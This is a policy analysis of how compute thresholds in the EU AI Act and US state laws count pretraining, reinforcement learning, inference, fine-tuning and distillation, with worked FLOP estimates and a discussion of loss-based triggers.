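The trade between training and inference is hard to measure, partly because a model has to learn to use a long chain of reasoning. In an October 2025 essay, *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference*, Ord tried to separate the gains from training itself from the gains from longer reasoning. On the hardest MATH problems, Ord found that reinforcement learning added 6 percentage points when answer length stayed the same. Chains up to 30 times as long added another 28 points, or 82% of the total gain. On two other benchmarks, Ord put the share from longer chains at 63% and 92%.

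These shares help estimate the cost of each answer, but they don't show that a model without the RL could have gained 28 points by writing 30 times as much. The RL made the longer chains productive, so a regulator who ignored the training would miss the cause of most of the improvement.

Ord also estimated, from the charts that OpenAI published with o1, that matching the gain from 100 times as much inference compute would take 10,000 times as much RL compute. Epoch AI doubts this figure. The charts have no numbers on their compute axes, and at smaller scales one RL method improved scores more than twice as steeply as another.

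*FC-SWE* (2026) gives a more direct comparison, using software agents. It trained a model with RL to learn from its failed attempts, then let both the original and the trained model retry each task until they succeeded. The trained model solved 52.8% of the tasks within two attempts. The original solved 61.1% within eleven, so extra attempts more than made up for the missing training, but the trained model solved 70.7% within eleven. The experiment tested a stage of RL rather than a tenfold difference in pretraining, and both models relied on a signal for when to stop.

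*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) added the compute used for repeated attempts to the Chinchilla calculation and found that this strengthens the case for training smaller models on more text. Two models with the same training FLOP can therefore perform differently when given the same amount of inference compute.

### Long agent tasks

Most of the evidence so far concerns questions with short answers, while many of the dangers that worry governments involve long series of actions. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has the most careful measurements of these longer tasks. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models with the same software on five benchmarks. They ran each task five times in each of two test conditions, and added earlier results from two sets of hacking tasks. The table gives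 the average gain from replacing the usual token budget with a much larger one.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised to | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
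| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The software results look worse than they are because the usual budgets were already large. The Decoder's *UK AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports a rise of about 25% on the two software benchmarks when the budget increased from one to ten million tokens. On HealthBench, a budget more than 600 times as large made almost no difference. The FrontierMath figure comes from only twelve problems. Checking again helped on Humanity's Last Exam, where models gained 15.5 points with software feedback on whether each answer was right and 8.3 points without it.

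On the shorter hacking tests, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. The longest test, The Last Ones, is a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI found that no model could finish it with a budget below 30 million tokens, but a large budget wasn't enough by itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest model in this test, stopped improving well short of the end, while the much newer Mythos Preview completed most of the steps. McFadyen and colleagues saw a similar pattern on FrontierMath, where the two oldest models levelled off first.

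Better models can also remove the need for a large token budget. AISI reported that by May 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks in its set of shorter hacking exercises, using at most 2.5 million tokens. Because AISI doesn't know how much training compute went into each model, these comparisons between generations can't separate the effect of more training from that of better methods. But they show that an older model often can't catch up with a newer one by running for longer.

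A high token count can also just reflect a larger task, since a 20-hour job should take more tokens than a one-hour job. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* makes this objection to Ord and proposes comparing the AI's cost with the cost of a person doing the same task. Extra inference compute is adding capability only when the AI's cost rises as a share of the human cost.

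In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) gave four commercial agents up to 100 million tokens on each of 14 open-ended problems, such as making a program faster, to see what happens when an agent keeps working on one problem. They compared each agent with the simple alternative of starting afresh many times and keeping the best result. Each of n + m independent attempts is equally likely to be the best, so the best of n beats the best of the other m with odds of n to m. On the Elo scale, the rating system from chess, those odds correspond to a lead of 400 × log₁₀(n/m) points. Ten times as many attempts therefore give a 400-point lead on any problem.

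Several agents beat this rate at first because they could build on their earlier work. At the largest budgets, all four were below it on the combined results, though they were still improving. On one packing puzzle, dividing the 100 million tokens among three parallel sessions worked better than using one long session or ten short ones. In a programming contest, the best human entrants kept learning and overtook the agents within days. Elo measures how often a longer run wins, but not by how much, so these results can't give an exchange rate between inference and training compute.

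More reasoning at each step can make an agent less successful. In *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a web-browsing agent's success rate rose from about 24% to 32.5% as its reasoning budget grew from 256 to 8,192 tokens, then fell to about 26% when the budget doubled again.

### How much the link has loosened

For science and mathematics questions, the evidence suggests that extra inference compute can replace about a tenfold increase in training compute. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP can sometimes match one trained with 10²⁵ by using perhaps 14 times as many tokens. None of the measurements of reasoning models shows the thousandfold jump in Ord's example. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP could therefore miss models that, with enough inference, perform like models somewhat above it. It still separates them from the far larger models at the frontier, which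 can also use extra inference.

The risk of a bigger jump is greatest where a program can easily tell success from failure. This includes some kinds of hacking, since an attacker usually knows whether an intrusion has worked, although real targets may notice thousands of failed attempts. Villalobos and Atkinson's extrapolation is the only estimate of a thousandfold or greater saving in training compute. It predates reasoning models, and newer models sometimes gain little or nothing from parallel attempts on hard mathematics.

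There is no good estimate yet of how much inference compute it takes to replace a given amount of training compute on long agent tasks. Measuring this would require models that differ in training compute but not in age or method, run on the same tasks with budgets of tens of millions of tokens. The results from AISI suggest that a weak model stops improving early on such tasks, so training still matters a great deal. Medical conversations and similar tasks gain little from a longer run, so extra inference compute can replace almost no training compute there.

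## Rules triggered by the compute used in training

The EU settled on its threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP before OpenAI released o1. California, New York and Illinois passed their laws afterwards and still used training compute as the trigger, but set the threshold higher, at 10²⁶. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold takes on duties to test, report or disclose, so the threshold needs to cover the models that most need testing.

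### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler base their case on scaling laws, which relate a model's training compute to its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Researchers fit these formulas to the results of many training runs and find that loss falls smoothly as compute rises. Abilities also improve, but sometimes in jumps. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic problems during development, and that scores rose well above chance only at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. A regulator therefore can't tell from a compute total which dangerous abilities a model has. Heim and Koessler want to use the total only to decide which models to examine.

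Training compute works well as a trigger for rules because a developer can estimate it before a run begins. Developers can't test a model's abilities until the model exists, and nobody knows how many users it will have until after release. A cloud company can also confirm how much compute was used without learning the developer's technical secrets. Heim and Koessler think a compute threshold can justify some precautions from the start, as long as the developer can drop them once tests show they are unnecessary.

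They add that evasion is largely self-defeating, because a developer who uses less compute to stay under a threshold gets a weaker model. This argument holds less well now, because a developer can do less pretraining and recover some of the difference through RL, training on text from a stronger model, or longer chains of reasoning. On science questions, longer answers alone can make up for roughly a tenfold cut in training compute.

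Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research arm, argued against thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She said that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that lawmakers overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities will appear at which scale. For example, Llama 3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, a far larger model released a year earlier, in 2023. The smaller model took about a fifth as many FLOP to train, by the formula for training compute. Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker raises relevant problems but lacks nuance about what a threshold should do, and misdescribes the laws that use one.

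They are right that a first filter can tolerate false alarms, since the harmless models it catches face only some extra paperwork and testing. Misses are more serious, and Hooker's point about obsolescence is a strong one here. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* cites research finding that improvements in language-model algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. If that pace has held since President Biden's order set its threshold in October 2023, a model that then needed 10²⁶ FLOP would now need about 6 × 10²⁴, below even the EU's threshold.

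Heim and Koessler accept that this is a reason to lower thresholds over time, but they also see reasons to raise them. Cheaper chips let more small developers exceed a fixed threshold, and experience may show that the models just above it pose little risk. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold without a new law, and California requires regular advice on whether to update its definitions.

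### What each law counts

Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if the "cumulative" compute used to train it exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Recital 111, one of the Act's explanatory passages, says that this total includes compute for all activities intended to improve the model's capabilities before deployment, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". Reinforcement learning clearly has that purpose too, though the recital doesn't name it. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that its model doesn't pose such a risk, and the Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold.

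The Commission's July 2025 guidelines allow developers to estimate the total in two ways. They can multiply the number of chips by their running time and the speed they achieved, or they can use a formula based on the model's design, such as the earlier 6 × parameters × tokens. The guidelines accept a 30% margin of error.

Heim and Koessler oppose the EU's broad count and would include only pretraining compute. They argue that the scaling laws describe only pretraining, that fine-tuning adds little compute, and that developers can't practically measure compute again after every change. The second reason no longer holds, since R1-Zero's RL took about a fifth as much compute as its pretraining. They also cite estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as five to twenty times more training compute would, which is a good reason to count post-training. Measurement is hard when many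 other people fine-tune a model, but the original developer knows how much compute its own RL used.

California's SB 53 counts the compute used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer. It doesn't mention synthetic data. New York and Illinois use the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, written before Illinois's SB 315 became law, finds that all three states define the main terms in much the same way.

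The states have two tiers of duties. Every developer of a model above the threshold must report serious safety incidents and publish a transparency report with each new model of that size. The report covers basics such as the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. A developer whose revenue also exceeds a set level, which is $500 million a year in California, must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and the steps it took to deal with those risks. It must also publish a framework explaining how it handles catastrophic risks, protects its model weights and governs internal use of its models. Illinois also requires these larger developers to hire outside auditors, and both Illinois and New York require them to keep the state informed about who owns them.

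| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| Company revenue matters | No | For the safety framework and risk summaries | For the safety framework and risk summaries | For the safety framework, risk summaries and audits |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
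| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million for a repeat violation |

A bipartisan draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would keep the 10²⁶ threshold but exempt companies with revenue of $50 million or less. It would also block, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate model development. The Future of Privacy Forum expects this to affect the three state laws more than any others.

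Neither Recital 111 nor SB 53 mentions failed runs. The natural reading excludes them, because a run whose weights the developer discards adds nothing to the released model. Estimates of training compute ordinarily leave out earlier test runs too. On the same reading, compute used before a crash counts if the run resumes from a checkpoint, because it helped produce the final weights. Neither law counts experiments, which can take most of a developer's research compute.

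### A model close to the EU's line

The example model from the section on reasoning models has 100 billion active parameters, and its pretraining took 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Suppose the developer adds RL in which the model generates 2.5 trillion tokens and then trains on all of them. The table applies the earlier rules of thumb for training and inference.

| Step | Calculation | FLOP | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
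| Pretraining | 6 × 10¹¹ × 14 × 10¹² | 8.4 × 10²⁴ | 8.4 × 10²⁴ |
| RL, updating the weights | 6 × 10¹¹ × 2.5 × 10¹² | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 9.9 × 10²⁴ |
| RL, generating the tokens | 2 × 10¹¹ × 2.5 × 10¹² | 0.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.04 × 10²⁵ |

The model exceeds the EU's threshold only if the last row counts. Under Recital 111, that row should count, since generating attempts is part of an activity meant to make the model more capable. Heim and Koessler's method would count only the first row.

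The same question arises in California at ten times the scale. SB 53 includes the compute used for reinforcement learning, and a developer can't do RL without generating attempts, so the last row probably counts there too. But a developer could do nearly the same computation in a different order, by generating the tokens in advance, saving them as a data set and fine-tuning the model on them later. The EU still counts the generation, as synthetic data, but in California the developer could argue that it was only preparing data.

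Discarded attempts can matter more than this. If the developer generates 10 trillion tokens and trains on the best quarter of them, generation takes 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the total rises to 1.19 × 10²⁵. The recital refers to the purpose of an activity, which suggests that the compute used to generate all 10 trillion tokens counts.

The Commission's 30% margin is much larger than the 5% that separates the last two rows of the table. A developer this close to the threshold can't be sure which side it is on, so the sensible course is to notify. Legal disputes are more likely over whether whole categories of work count towards the total. Epoch AI says that existing rules miss the compute used for reward models, though the recital seems broad enough to include it. Rules also tend to count the compute used to train a distilled model but not the compute used to train the larger model it was distilled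 from.

Even a complete count would treat every FLOP alike. Epoch AI estimates that if OpenAI had used o1's extra training compute for more pretraining of GPT-4o, GPT-4o would barely have improved. Two models with the same total training compute can therefore have very different abilities, depending on how much of it went to RL. Weighting each kind of compute by its contribution would correct for this, but Epoch AI says researchers poorly understand how much each kind contributes and understand even less about how the kinds interact.

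### Which models the thresholds catch now

In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models of 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had just put the industry's best models at roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

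Both could be right, since companies release several smaller models for each of their largest. Sacks's figure is at least feasible. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000 chips. OpenAI had about 500,000 at the start of that year, and he thought using so many of them on one run for months would have been irresponsible. The largest companies have bought much more computing power since then.

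If McCandlish is right, the state laws don't require a transparency report for most new models from Anthropic, one of the world's leading developers. Anthropic would still need a safety framework, because the laws require one from any large enough company that has trained even one model above 10²⁶ operations. The EU's threshold is a tenth of that, so it probably covers most of the models that the state laws don't.

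Anthropic has asked for a lower threshold in the United States as well. Its June proposal for a federal law (Anthropic, 2026) would cover developers of models above 10²⁵ FLOP that also pass one of two financial tests: annual AI revenue above $500 million, or an AI research and development budget above $1 billion a year. These developers would have to test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would also have to publish a report on these risks at least every six months, which an independent evaluator would review. Anthropic adds that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later, as dangerous models become cheaper to train.

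Sacks objected that a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is about one hundredth of the compute used to train the leading models and would burden smaller developers, who have less revenue over which to spread the cost of compliance. At the rate training compute has been growing, the threshold is about three years behind the frontier. The cost of a training run also supports his objection. H100-type chips do about three times as much work as the A100s described earlier. If they run at 40% of full speed and rent for $2 an hour, 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $15 million, which many companies can afford.

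This is a fair objection to a threshold of 10²⁵ on its own, such as the EU's. It is much weaker against Anthropic's June proposal, which exempts any company that meets neither financial test, whatever the size of its model. EconoTimes reports Sacks's criticism without mentioning those tests.

### Company size as the trigger

Anthropic's proposal covers only developers that exceed both a model threshold and a company threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan went further and made company spending the main trigger. Epoch AI also suggests that rules for whole organisations would avoid arguments over how to define training compute. A company that spends billions on AI would have the same duties whether it improved its models through pretraining, RL or synthetic data. An auditor can check its spending, and the duties can cover a collection of small models or work that never leads to a release.

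Tests based on spending also have gaps. If the final run takes an eighth of a developer's research compute, as Epoch AI estimates for MiniMax, the $15 million run implies total spending of about $120 million, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP implies about $1.2 billion. Anthropic's $1 billion test is therefore roughly what a developer would have to spend to train a model at the states' threshold. On the same assumptions, a start-up with little revenue that spends $900 million could train a model with about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP and have no obligations under Anthropic's proposal. These figures are rough because rental prices vary and MiniMax may be unusual, but the gap is real, and a very well-funded young company may be the sort of developer that takes risks to catch up.

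California's revenue test also responds slowly to growth because it uses revenue from the previous calendar year. A company whose sales rise sharply in February can avoid the framework duty until the following January. The law counts the revenue of affiliated companies together, which prevents a developer from staying under the threshold by splitting itself in two.

How a law combines its tests matters as much as the thresholds it sets. A law that covers only large models from large companies spares the small developers Sacks worries about, but it misses any dangerous model that is small or comes from a small company. A law that requires only one of the two tests covers more dangerous models, but also more harmless ones. The states combine these approaches by giving basic duties to any developer of a model above 10²⁶ FLOP and further duties to large companies. This structure seems sensible,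 but it would work better with a lower compute threshold, because few small companies train models above 10²⁶ FLOP.

A company trigger also does not specify which of the company's models need testing. Anthropic's proposal partly addresses this by requiring a full public report for a new model that is materially more capable than its predecessors in one of the four areas of danger, or that has weaker safeguards.

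### Pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed tracking loss directly instead of the compute that lowers it. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives results for its own models on part of the company's codebase that it had kept out of training. The measure is log-perplexity, another name for loss:

Loss = −(average of ln *p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next

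A perfect predictor would score zero. The last column below converts each score into a typical probability for the right token, assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms. The Microsoft result comes from the company's announcement, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
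| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 44% |
| First OpenAI model to produce major results on open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects the next leap | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit, based on loss and other measurements, and not to cross it until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to current checks of a model's written reasoning. He proposes this limit as an industry standard, but a law could also impose duties once a model's loss falls below a set figure.

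Loss has the advantage of reflecting better methods as well as more compute. If a developer learns to get twice as much from each FLOP, its loss falls even though its compute total stays the same. This matters more now that progress has sped up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found from OpenAI's data that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the older rate but takes less than five months at the newer one. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only in small part to AI doing the research. Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may come from the way OpenAI measured loss.

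The great weakness of loss is that it doesn't reflect anything done after pretraining. Pachocki concedes that reasoning greatly improves what a model can do without lowering its loss. On OpenAI's own chart, as thezvi observes, GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. A trigger set somewhat below GPT-4's loss would have missed nearly all of OpenAI's reasoning models in that period, including some far more capable than GPT-4.

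Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which included Anthropic's own loss curve. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But a limit based on loss doesn't account for RL and could push developers towards it, since a company at the agreed limit could keep improving its model by moving compute from pretraining to RL. A compute threshold that includes RL, like California's, doesn't have this problem.

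Loss is also difficult to compare between companies' models, because it is an average per token and models split text into tokens in different ways. If one model divides a passage into 100 tokens with an average loss of 0.8, and another divides it into 80 longer tokens with an average of 1.0, both have a total loss of 80 and predict the passage equally well. Microsoft could compare its model with OpenAI's only because both models use the same tokens and OpenAI gave Microsoft access to the test data. Microsoft suggests measuring loss per byte of text instead, which solves this problem. Developers would still need shared test data that none of them had trained on, and a model trained mostly on code would have an advantage on a test made of code.

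A developer could also make a model score badly on purpose. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Suppose one token in a hundred contains a Z and the model gives each of these a probability of one in a million. Each of these tokens then has a loss of 13.8, compared with 0.76 for a typical token. This raises the average loss by about 0.13, so a model at 0.76 looks almost like GPT-4. An inspector would notice a missing letter, but subtler versions are easy to imagine.

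Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit on loss over no limit, though they prefer other ways of slowing development. As a legal trigger, loss would work best alongside compute. The law could cover any model that exceeds a compute total or scores below a certain loss, so that a developer with unusually efficient methods couldn't avoid it by keeping a low FLOP count. The loss test wouldn't help with a small model that owes its abilities to RL. Covering that model would require tests of what it can do once finished, which have their own difficulties.

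### Counting the compute used after release

Soon after o1 appeared, Caputo (2025) argued in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws built around pretraining no longer fitted the way companies were improving their models. He found the EU's idea of cumulative compute hard to apply to reasoning models and named inference compute as something for regulators to monitor. Some inference compute already counts towards the EU's cumulative total, because Recital 111 includes inference that helps to train a model. The recital covers only compute used before deployment, so it excludes the compute used to serve customers.

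Adding up that compute would mostly measure popularity. With the example model, 100 million short answers a day take 10²² FLOP. Models needed at least 30 million tokens for AISI's 32-step simulated attack, and the example model would use 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to process that many. A day of answering everyday questions therefore uses as much compute as about 1,700 attacks of that minimum size. A threshold on the total would quickly catch the popular chatbot but might never catch a specialised hacking service with a few dozen customers.

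A model's total inference compute also keeps rising for as long as people use it. If the law added this total to the training count, the example model would pass 10²⁵ FLOP after 160 days of short answers, without becoming any more capable. The same model with a tenth of the customers would take more than four years. A developer could delay its duties by releasing a new version every few months, if the count for each version started from that version's own training compute.

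The number of people who use a model still matters for some harms. A biased answer, for example, does more damage when a hundred million people receive it. Heim and Koessler suggest combining training compute with the number of users to find the most widely used models, and the AI Act already allows the Commission to consider user numbers when it designates a model below the threshold. Counting users is simpler than counting FLOP for this purpose, because a service with longer chains of reasoning can use 40 times as much compute to give the same number of answers.

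The compute available for a single task is the useful figure for dangers that depend on what one person can do with a model. An operator can limit this compute and a regulator can ask what the limit is, although a user may split one job among several accounts. Anyone who runs an open-weight model sets their own limit. When training ends, the developer can report a fixed figure for training compute but not for compute per task, because another operator may allow a hundred times more.

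## Rules on fine-tuned, distilled and otherwise changed models

After a developer releases a model, thousands of other companies may train it further. One might adapt it to a hospital's vocabulary, and another might make it far better at finding software flaws. The law then has to specify whether the result is still the same model and who is responsible for it. Under Recital 97 of the AI Act, fine-tuning can turn a general-purpose model into a new one, but the Act has no test for when that happens. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) provide one based on compute.

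### The one-third rule

The test applies only to those other than the original developer. In the Commission's view, a model's life begins with its large pretraining run and includes everything the original developer later does to the model, even after release. The developer has to keep its documents and risk assessments up to date through each round of fine-tuning, but fine-tuning doesn't create a new model. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final texts, lists this among the points that the Commission clarified in the final version.

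Under the EU AI Act, a company that changes another developer's model becomes the "provider" of the changed model, and so legally responsible for it, if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission treats a change as likely to be significant if the company used more than a third as much compute to make it as the original developer used to train the model.

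If a developer keeps its training compute secret, as many do, the outsider modifying the model should try to estimate it. If that fails, the Commission uses a third of a legal threshold instead. That threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP for a model that already counts as a systemic risk and 10²³ FLOP for any other. The Commission generally treats a language model trained with more than 10²³ FLOP as general-purpose.

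| Original training compute (FLOP) | Limit if the modifier knows it or can estimate it | Limit otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10²⁵ (systemic risk) | 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 6 × 10²⁴ | 2 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²² |
| 3 × 10²³ | 10²³ | 3.3 × 10²² |

Suppose a company takes the largest of these models and spends 5 × 10²³ FLOP training it to find software flaws. This is a sixtieth of the original compute and a twentieth of the limit, and would cost about $750,000 at the rental prices used earlier. The company stays below the limit however much the model's behaviour changes, and could spend almost $15 million before crossing it. If it spent the same 5 × 10²³ FLOP on the smallest model in the table, it would exceed that model's limit five times over, though the result would probably be much less dangerous.

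The Commission's draft of April 2025 was far stricter. It set a fixed limit of around 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*, and the company in the example would have used more than 150 times that amount. The Commission defends a relative limit by pointing out that training a large model on a given amount of data takes more compute than training a small one. It didn't want to discourage people from working on small models.

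That is a reason for the limit to rise with a model's size, but the limit also rises with the amount of text the original developer used. By the rule of thumb for training compute, a third of the compute means a third of the tokens for the same model. An outsider would therefore have to train the earlier 100-billion-parameter example model on about 4.7 trillion tokens to become its provider. Very few companies that adapt a model have that much new text. The Commission concedes that few changes may meet the test now and expects the number to grow.

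The one-third figure is only indicative, and the guidelines don't bind the courts. The European Commission could in principle pursue a modifier who stayed below the limit but clearly transformed a model. Its *General FAQ* gives modifiers little reason to expect this, since it describes the limit as high enough to exclude most fine-tuning.

### What a modifier owes

A company that crosses the limit with an ordinary model has fairly light duties. It must document the change, including any new sources of training data, and can do so by adding to the original developer's documentation. It also needs a copyright policy and a public summary of training content, both covering only the new data.

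The duties are much heavier if the original model counted as a systemic risk. The European Commission presumes that the changed model does too, so the modifier must notify the Commission and meet all the duties for such models. The FAQ mentions only the duty to document the change, which could mislead a company in this position. The Commission requires the full set because the original developer can't reasonably foresee the effect of such a large change. This suggests that the original developer should allow for smaller changes in its own risk assessment.

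Some changes push a model over the threshold for systemic risk without giving either the original developer or the outsider who changed it a clear duty to notify. For example, a developer might train a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the threshold, and an outsider might then add 2 × 10²⁴, bringing the total to 1.1 × 10²⁵. The outsider added less than a third of the original compute, so it isn't a provider under the test, and the original developer didn't do the training that crossed the threshold. If the outsider had added 3.5 × 10²⁴ instead, it would have become the provider. It would then have had to count the original compute too, and the new model would have been presumed to pose a systemic risk.

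### California's approach

Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that the law counts a developer's later training. A model trained with 9.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP therefore comes under the law if its developer adds RL worth 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The transparency report is also due before the developer deploys a substantially modified version of an existing model. The legislation tracker LegiPlex summarises this duty as covering "new or modified AI systems". The law does not define "substantially" as a fraction of training compute, so the developer first decides whether a change qualifies.

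A standard like this can catch a change that takes little compute but matters a great deal. It doesn't reach everyone who makes such a change, because SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act impose duties only on model developers, as CSIS notes. A company that downloads a model and spends 5 × 10²³ FLOP on it has itself done far less than 10²⁶ FLOP of training, so it most likely falls outside the law. The vetoed SB 1047 went further, with a controversial duty to be able to shut down a model, including modified versions. The newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York all left that duty out.

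### How little compute a large change can take

The Commission set the limit at a third because it expected a change of that size to alter a model significantly. Much smaller changes have already done so, for example the RL that produced R1-Zero's large gain in mathematics with only a fifth as much compute as pretraining. If an outside company had carried out that RL on DeepSeek's base model, the company wouldn't have become a provider under the one-third test. Epoch AI warned in 2025 that if RL keeps producing gains at this rate, a future model could use a fraction of the compute in a legal threshold and still be far more capable than the models lawmakers had in mind.

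A stage of RL also made the software agent in the 2026 FC-SWE experiment more successful. Gains like these can take little compute because pretraining has already supplied most of the knowledge. Further training has to make the model use that knowledge reliably, and the trainer can spend all the compute on the tasks they care about, such as hacking.

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites research that found large gains in capability from a range of cheap methods. Some of these methods, such as giving the model tools, involve no training, so a test based on training compute can't detect them. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards, even when nobody intends it to.

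### Who can still enforce a rule after a change

Many developers let customers fine-tune a model through a hosted service. The customer uploads examples, and the developer trains the model on its own machines and keeps the changed weights there. The developer can inspect the examples, limit the amount of training and cut off a customer, and a regulator can require it to do so. The European Commission says that control over the weights may help determine who counts as the modifier. If the original developer does, the change is part of its own model's lifecycle and its existing duties cover it, however little compute the customer used. A developer's checks can still miss a harmful change, which is one reason to keep monitoring customers after fine-tuning.

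Someone who downloads a model's weights can train them further on a private machine. The original developer can then rely only on its licence, and must discover a breach before it can act. If the developer wants the AI Act's open-source exemptions, the licence must let people modify and redistribute the model freely, although the Commission accepts narrow terms that forbid seriously dangerous uses.

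A regulator who wants to act against a downloaded and altered model must first find the person who altered it. The websites that host models are an obvious place to look. According to Williams and colleagues, Hugging Face reportedly held over 900,000 models by early 2025, many of them apparently modified versions of others. A hosting site can remove a harmful version, but it can't remove copies that people have already downloaded.

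When a developer distills a model from another company's outputs, the student model has its own weights, and the teacher's weights stay with the teacher's developer. The teacher's developer can close accounts that send suspicious numbers of requests and complain that the account holders broke its terms of use. It has no control over the student model afterwards, and it may never detect the copying. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) describes foreign developers buying logs of conversations that other people held through legitimate accounts. The one-third test doesn't fit this case well, because the student isn't an altered copy of the teacher. The student's developer is the provider of its own model and answers to the regulators in any market where it does business.

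### Measures against unauthorised distillation

Compute totals give very little information about distillation. When a developer trains on private text from another model, the European Commission counts the compute used to generate that text, including discarded samples, but not the compute used to train the teacher model or any reward models. This exclusion settles a point that Recital 111 left open.

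Most of the compute behind a distilled model can go uncounted. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the ability of a language model called BERT with 3% of BERT's training compute. Nobody has shown that the same ratio holds for today's largest models, but developers now routinely produce their smaller models by distillation.

Distilling a model can also take very little compute. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that about 24,000 fake accounts had sent Claude 16 million requests, according to *美国加速立法应对'对抗性蒸馏'* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site Huxiu. If each exchange came to 2,000 tokens, training a student model with 100 billion active parameters on all of them would take about 2 × 10²² FLOP, less than 1/400 of the compute used to pretrain the example model.

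American politicians have mostly turned to sanctions instead. In April, Representative Bill Huizenga proposed the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. According to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*, the bill would have the government identify companies in China and Russia that improperly extract the abilities of American models, then consider putting them on the Commerce Department's trade blacklist or using the president's emergency economic powers against them. A House committee on China also wanted prosecutors to look at such cases. The administration promised a crackdown in April too, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese firms 'exploiting' U.S. AI models* (2026).

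Existing law is hard to use against distillation attacks. Huxiu explains that American prosecutors can rarely use the computer fraud law against the people involved, because those people are abroad. A trade-secret claim requires proof that particular outputs gave a rival its abilities, which is hard to show. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun sharing information to detect the practice. A bipartisan bill reported in October would have NIST, the federal standards agency, write guidance on it (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

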